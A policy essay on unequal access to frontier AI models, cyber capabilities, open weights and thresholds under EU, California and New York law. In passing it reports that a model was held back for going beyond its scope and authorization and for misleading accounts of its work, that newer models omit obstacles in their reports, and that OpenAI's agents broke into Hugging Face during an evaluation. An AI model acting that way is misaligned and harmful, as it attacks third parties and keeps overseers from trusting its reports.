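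OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber capabilities much more tightly, to a small group of testers, because it had concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It planned to add more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

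Different levels of access make it harder for customers to judge what they are buying. OpenAI measured its published cybersecurity results for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so they don't describe the version most people get. The restrictions are also imperfect. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and account monitoring are meant to catch requests the model doesn't refuse.

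Some versions never reach customers. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it was holding the model back. One reason was that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The other was how the model told users about the work it had done. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

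GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. It ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts to exploit recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 50.5% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models in its highest category of cyber risk and restricted them.

The new models still have problems similar to those that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that both GPT-6.2 models more often omit obstacles they met when describing their work. In early tests, they were also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI adjusted the refusal limits and is investigating the omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be safer than GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers can't check because they never had access to the earlier model.

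OpenAI says it delayed these releases for safety reasons, and the explanation is more credible because the delays cost it potential sales. It also has a commercial interest in the restricted programmes. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Better hardware wouldn't have shortened any of the delays, because OpenAI already had the machines to run the models, and testers and ordinary customers both send their requests to a host. Price wasn't the obstacle either, since GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra and is almost as good at exploiting browser flaws.

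### Who is left behind

Small security firms are among those most affected by staged access. A large bank or power company has a good chance of getting into a programme for protectors of critical infrastructure, but a two-person security firm may not qualify, even if it finds flaws in software that the bank uses. The firm can use open-weight models instead, but AISI found that these were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

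Universities can get ordinary hosted access quickly. OpenAI included its education plan in the launch of GPT-6.2, so students and staff at subscribing universities could use the model on the first day. This access is much less useful to researchers who study how a model works, because they need to inspect and change its parameters. They also can't repeat an experiment after the host withdraws the model. The alternative is to rent a machine for about $323,000 a year, which may partly explain why scientists mostly adopt much smaller models than developers build.

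Access to machines also differs greatly between countries. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps where the largest cloud companies keep their AI chips. Countries in the "Compute North" have chips suited to training, those in the "Compute South" have chips more useful for running finished models, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no public cloud AI chips. The study covers only public clouds. It also predates the construction boom of 2025 and 2026, so some countries may have changed groups.

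Countries without the chips to run these models may have wide access to AI but very little control over it. A hospital in such a country can use a host abroad, perhaps at the same price as a hospital next to the data centre. But it has to send patients' data across a border, and its own government has little power over the host. If the host or the host's government ends the service, the hospital can't switch to a domestic one.

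### How far competition spreads access

The optimistic view is that these disadvantages are shrinking without much intervention. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen quickly, and competing hosts already sell open models for a fraction of what closed ones cost. Eastwood reports that open models took 13 weeks to match the benchmark performance of a new closed model in 2025, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. On this view, a small firm or a poor country needs only an internet connection and time for prices to fall and open models to catch up.

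For everyday use, this argument is largely right. The university in the example could give 10,000 students a capable open model for about $700 a month, which most universities could afford. It is weaker for research on the models themselves, for data that can't leave the country and for capabilities that a developer withholds. The argument also depends on a few developers continuing to publish strong models. Nagle worries that countries with little money will rely only on open models from China, which would reduce American influence. He wants the United States to invest in frontier models as well as data centres.

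Public computing is the most direct response for researchers. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024 to give researchers computing time and other resources. Such programmes are a poor way to provide ordinary chatbot use. Renting one H200 server for a year costs $323,000, which would buy 1.4 trillion tokens from hosts at the 2025 average price, far more than most universities could use. Public machines are more valuable for work that hosts don't sell, such as training new models or examining a model's parameters.

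Some countries have trained their own models. In 2025, Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has up to 70 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the largest version takes up 70 GB, so a ministry could run it on a single H200 GPU without depending on a foreign host. A national model of this size is unlikely to match the most capable models, but it can serve languages and legal requirements that large developers neglect. A government that mainly wants protection against losing access could instead run a foreign open-weight model on domestic servers, which avoids the cost of training.

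None of this would give a country the cyber capabilities that OpenAI reserves for its testers. Its government would have to negotiate access with the company or wait until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

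## What does the gap change for the regulation of frontier AI?

The capability lag gives governments some time to prepare for a dangerous capability before it spreads, but little control over it afterwards. Most new laws on frontier AI apply to developers that train very large models. Through these laws, a government can learn when a capability first appears, but the laws often don't cover the cheaper models that reach the same level later.

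### The argument from a period of limited access

The policy researcher Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the lag an "adaptation buffer". The argument for using it has four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in models that only a few organisations can run.
2. Governments can identify those organisations and oversee them.
3. The same capabilities later spread to hardware that nobody can oversee.
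4. Governments and companies can build useful defences before that happens.

If all four hold, governments should test new models early and use the interval to prepare defences. Toner expects that trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading would fail, because any fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

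A government can track how fast the best models are improving by following the largest developers. But to stop novices from using AI to attack a power grid, it has to consider every model above a fixed level of skill, and there are more of those each year. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) urged more work on limiting the harm a capability does once it has spread, because controlling its spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

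### Where dangerous skills appear first

Closed models have always led AISI's cyber tests, so dangerous cyber skills have so far appeared first in models that few organisations control. The models' size is only part of the reason so few control them. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol nearly matches GPT-6.2 Astra at exploiting browser flaws, which suggests that the skill doesn't require the largest model, but outsiders can't run either one because OpenAI keeps the parameters private. If someone stole and published the parameters, outsiders could be running the models within days.

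A small model might also catch up sooner in one risky skill than general benchmarks suggest. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student came close to its teacher by learning from worked solutions, and someone could try the same with examples of cyberattacks. The published evidence doesn't show this happening, since open-weight models lag about as long on cyber tasks as on general benchmarks. But these tests cover general-purpose models that developers have published, and a criminal group wouldn't submit its own model for testing.

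Toner raises a related worry that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no time to prepare.

### Who can be overseen

Only a few companies can train a frontier model, because it takes a huge cluster of chips. Running someone else's model takes much less. A server with eight H200 chips, enough for Kimi K2 Thinking, costs about $6,200 to rent for a week. Even at its theoretical maximum speed, the same server would need decades to do the 10²⁵ operations that European law associates with the most advanced models:

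10²⁵ operations ÷ (8 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) = 1.3 × 10⁹ seconds, or 40 years

A cloud company that watches for giant training runs would therefore never notice a customer who rents one server to run an existing model.

Knowing who the developers are doesn't guarantee that anyone knows what their models are doing. In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had powered the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and that the attack had happened during an evaluation. OpenAI is among the easiest developers to identify, but its agents attacked another company before anyone stopped them.

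### Whether the interval is long enough

The useful interval starts when defenders can foresee a capability:

time to prepare = date of wide availability − date when defenders can foresee the capability

Suppose a developer finds in January that its new model can break into hospital networks. It announces this in April, and in October an open-weight model can do the same. Hospitals have six months to prepare, but they would have had nine if the developer had warned them in January. Toner wants to lengthen the time to prepare through modest delays before wide release and better forecasts of what the next models will be able to do.

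She suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Most of these steps would take longer than the lag, which is four to twelve months by recent measurements.

Legislation is even slower. New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The law takes effect about eighteen months later, on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A government that waits for a dangerous capability to appear before drafting a law will usually be too late, so it needs the agencies, budgets and powers in place beforehand.

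Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restricting access gains a few months at most and that governments should invest in resilience instead. They point to fuzzers, programs that search for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders' deeper access to the systems they were testing helped them make fuzzers a core part of their work.

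That precedent fits large software companies better than schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe as under-defended. They also concede that early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage before defenders adapted, and that the US federal government is bad at the coordinated work that resilience requires. They make a strong case against relying on restrictions, but give little reason to expect resilience to be ready in time.

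### Who has duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the provider, usually the developer that first makes a model available in the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. A website that only stores a model's files, such as Hugging Face, isn't the provider.

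Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model. A recall can end hosted access and close the official download page, but it can't delete copies that people already have.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version if:

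training compute of the modification > training compute of the original ÷ 3

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't binding, and the one-third rule is only an indication of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

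The table applies the rule to three common modifications. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token. The last row uses the lower fallback limit and an assumed length of 10,000 tokens for each of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its student models.

| Modification | Training operations | Limit | New provider? |
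|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy of Kimi K2, by rounding alone | none | 9.9 × 10²³ | No |
| Fine-tune of Kimi K2 on 1 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 9.9 × 10²³ | No |
| 32-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's answers | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²² | No |

The person fine-tuning Kimi K2 would need to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

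Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Chen and colleagues found that rounding a model's parameters, which uses no training compute, can weaken its safety training. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes affect risk. Smaller changes are presumably foreseeable, so this reasoning suggests that the provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk should test the compressed and fine-tuned versions people are likely to run. The guidelines don't spell this out, and the duty wouldn't exist for a model without systemic risk.

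Distillation weakens the connection further. When calculating a model's training compute, a provider can leave out the compute used to train the teacher. For the systemic-risk test, it must count the compute used to generate training examples that aren't public. If another company trains its own student on the answers of a model with systemic risk, the student doesn't inherit that status. This is less clear when a developer distils its own model, because the guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle.

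Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some documentation duties, but their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, because its licence sets a commercial condition for large hosts and the Commission rejects licences that charge for use above a certain scale.

### Thresholds in California and New York

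The two American laws set a higher compute threshold and add a test of the developer's size. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers of these models have additional duties if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Every developer of a model above the compute threshold has to publish a transparency report with details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

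New York first took a different approach to small models. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes a clause that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The clause would not have covered models that are cheap to distill, such as the 32-billion-parameter model in the table. Training that model would cost about $5,000 if the developer rented H200 chips at $4.61 an hour and used 40% of their maximum speed. Generating the training examples would add $8,000 at a dollar per million tokens.

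New York's final RAISE Act adopts California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), so it apparently no longer includes the distillation clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the law now defines large developers by revenue instead of compute.

| Law | Models covered | Developers with the most duties |
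|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others | Any provider of a model with systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million |
| New York, as first signed | Above 10²⁶ operations, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Defined by compute |
| New York, final version | As in California | Defined by revenue |

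Congress may change how these laws fit together. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new draft of the federal FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws less strict than itself and would expand the reporting of safety incidents. The bill had not passed by 1 December 2026.

### Capable models below every threshold

Several models that match earlier frontier models fall below all these thresholds. The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the figure for GPT-5's compute is speculative.

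| Model | Score | Training operations | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 133 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | about 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, February 2026 | 145 | at most 7.6 × 10²⁴, if trained on 36 trillion tokens | No | No |

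Qwen 3.5 Flash shows the problem most clearly because it fits on one gaming card and roughly matches the best models of spring 2025. The compute figure assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token:

6 × 35 billion parameters × 36 trillion tokens = 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

The true number of tokens could be higher, and later stages of training add to the total, but reaching the European threshold would take 48 trillion tokens, and reaching the American ones would take ten times as many. Alibaba's large revenue doesn't matter in California, because the revenue test applies only to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold. Kimi K3 is a closer case in Europe. With 104 billion active parameters, it would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2.

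The index measures general ability, so this doesn't show that Qwen 3.5 Flash is dangerous. But if the frontier models of spring 2025 had been able to help a novice build a weapon, a similar model running on a gaming card could have had the same ability ten months later without crossing any of these thresholds.

The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This power is useful for regulating an unusually efficient frontier model, but less useful for a model that matches last year's frontier, because the Commission says the required level of capability will rise over time. The Commission might still be able to designate a weaker model based on its impact if many people use it.

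Lower thresholds would cover more models, and both the Commission and California have procedures for revising their definitions. But to keep covering models of a given capability, a threshold would have to fall as fast as training becomes more efficient. At a 2.8-fold gain per year, the rate between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would fall to 5.8 × 10²² within five years. That is less than the 10²³ operations the Commission considers typical for a model with 1 billion parameters. By then, regulators would be supervising hundreds of minor developers.

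### Duties for hosts and cloud companies

Regulators could also require companies to know who runs powerful models on their hardware. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. A company that hosts a model can read its customers' requests, but one that rents out bare servers usually knows only who pays and how many chips they use.

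Identity checks would make it easier to trace an attack made through a host and might deter careless criminals. They could also reduce unnecessary refusals, because a host that has verified a hospital's security team could allow more of its requests. But a cloud company would have to check customers who rent a single eight-chip server, most of whom have ordinary reasons for doing so. Someone who owns such a server, or who rents from a company in another country, could avoid the checks.

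American policy has so far paid more attention to the customer's country. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. The latest draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them from there. Such rules can make it harder to train the next frontier model, but they can do little about a model that already runs on a few desktop computers. Toner makes the same point about export controls and anyone with eight chips in a basement.

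### Tracking downloads and conversions

Regulators could use download records to see which models spread fastest and whose conversions people rely on. Longpre and colleagues have published their data with a dashboard for such monitoring. The task is more manageable than the number of models suggests because downloads are concentrated on a few pages. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of the pages on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads. With 2.96 million public models, that is about 44,000 pages.

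A less popular model can still be dangerous, though, because a criminal needs only one copy, which could come from any of the other 2.9 million pages. The records also depend on uploaders to say where a model came from. Longpre and colleagues trace a conversion to the parent model listed in its documentation, or credit the uploader if none is listed, so an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave that line blank. The records don't include copies that people share outside Hugging Face.

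Tracking would be most useful for warning users. If researchers found a hidden flaw in a popular conversion, Hugging Face could use its logs to estimate how many people had downloaded the conversion and notify those with accounts.

### Releasing weights in stages

A developer could give a model's weights first to selected testers and defenders, and to everyone later. The Commission's guidelines allow this to some extent, since an open-source licence may include reasonable safety measures, such as user verification, if they don't unfairly discriminate by country of origin. But recipients can copy the weights, so each limited stage lasts only as long as none of them shares the weights with others.

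American developers want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it on the condition that they release capable open-weight models at regular intervals, each after an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that this would give companies an alternative to Chinese models, which it says are easier to trick into breaking their rules.

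The risk of each release depends on what people can already download. If a new American model is no better at cyberattacks than the best Chinese open-weight model, publishing it gives attackers little they didn't have, but a more capable model would add more risk. The institute also wants American models to be good enough to beat their Chinese competitors, and it admits that the range between too weak and too dangerous is narrow. Evaluators would have to test each model with its safety training removed, because the developer can't stop users from removing it.

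### A defence that needed open weights

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of defenders needing a model they could run themselves. The company's staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. They first sent the material to leading closed models through commercial hosts. The hosts' safety filters blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands and exploit code.

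The team then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. By Hugging Face's account, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems. The disclosure doesn't mention compression, but The AI Wire's summary of a later Hugging Face report describes the model as quantized.

Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that a policy based on a model's country of origin would not have accounted for its value to the defenders. Hugging Face itself draws a more modest lesson, advising companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It says the case is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

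That seems right. Closed developers could approve security teams in advance, which would solve the problem of refusals, but victims would still have to send stolen passwords to another company. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and still good enough for the job. The case supports keeping such models available, but it doesn't show that developers should publish the weights of their newest models immediately.

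Hugging Face also had chips and specialists that most victims lack. Commenting on the disclosure, one reader claimed that GLM-5.2 runs on four DGX Sparks, which have 512 GB of memory in total. That is plausible for a compressed version. Another reader asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be good enough for a smaller company. This question matters more to a company with a single gaming card, and it still needs a proper test.

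### The dispute over open weights

Critics of open weights worry most about uses that nobody can see. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that capable models on local hardware have made it impossible to detect their use in developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Conversations with a local model are largely undetectable, but a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to concentrate on those later steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Cyberattacks involve fewer steps that governments can screen, so the critics' argument is stronger there.

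Supporters of open-weight models answer that restrictions would weaken competition and push development abroad. In July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions", according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. They also argue that outside researchers can find weaknesses in a model they can inspect. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

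Companies on both sides have a financial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft sells access to such models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed the letter. But The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, whose low prices threaten their business. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but a company's signature on the letter is weak evidence of which laws it wants.

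According to the same report, the White House prefers bans on particular models to a ban on all Chinese open weights. A targeted ban could stop American hosts from offering a model and keep law-abiding companies from using it, but criminals who had already downloaded the file could ignore the ban. If the government had banned GLM-5.2 before July 2026, Hugging Face's staff would have had to find another model during an attack. OpenAI's agents ran on a closed model, so the ban would not have affected them.
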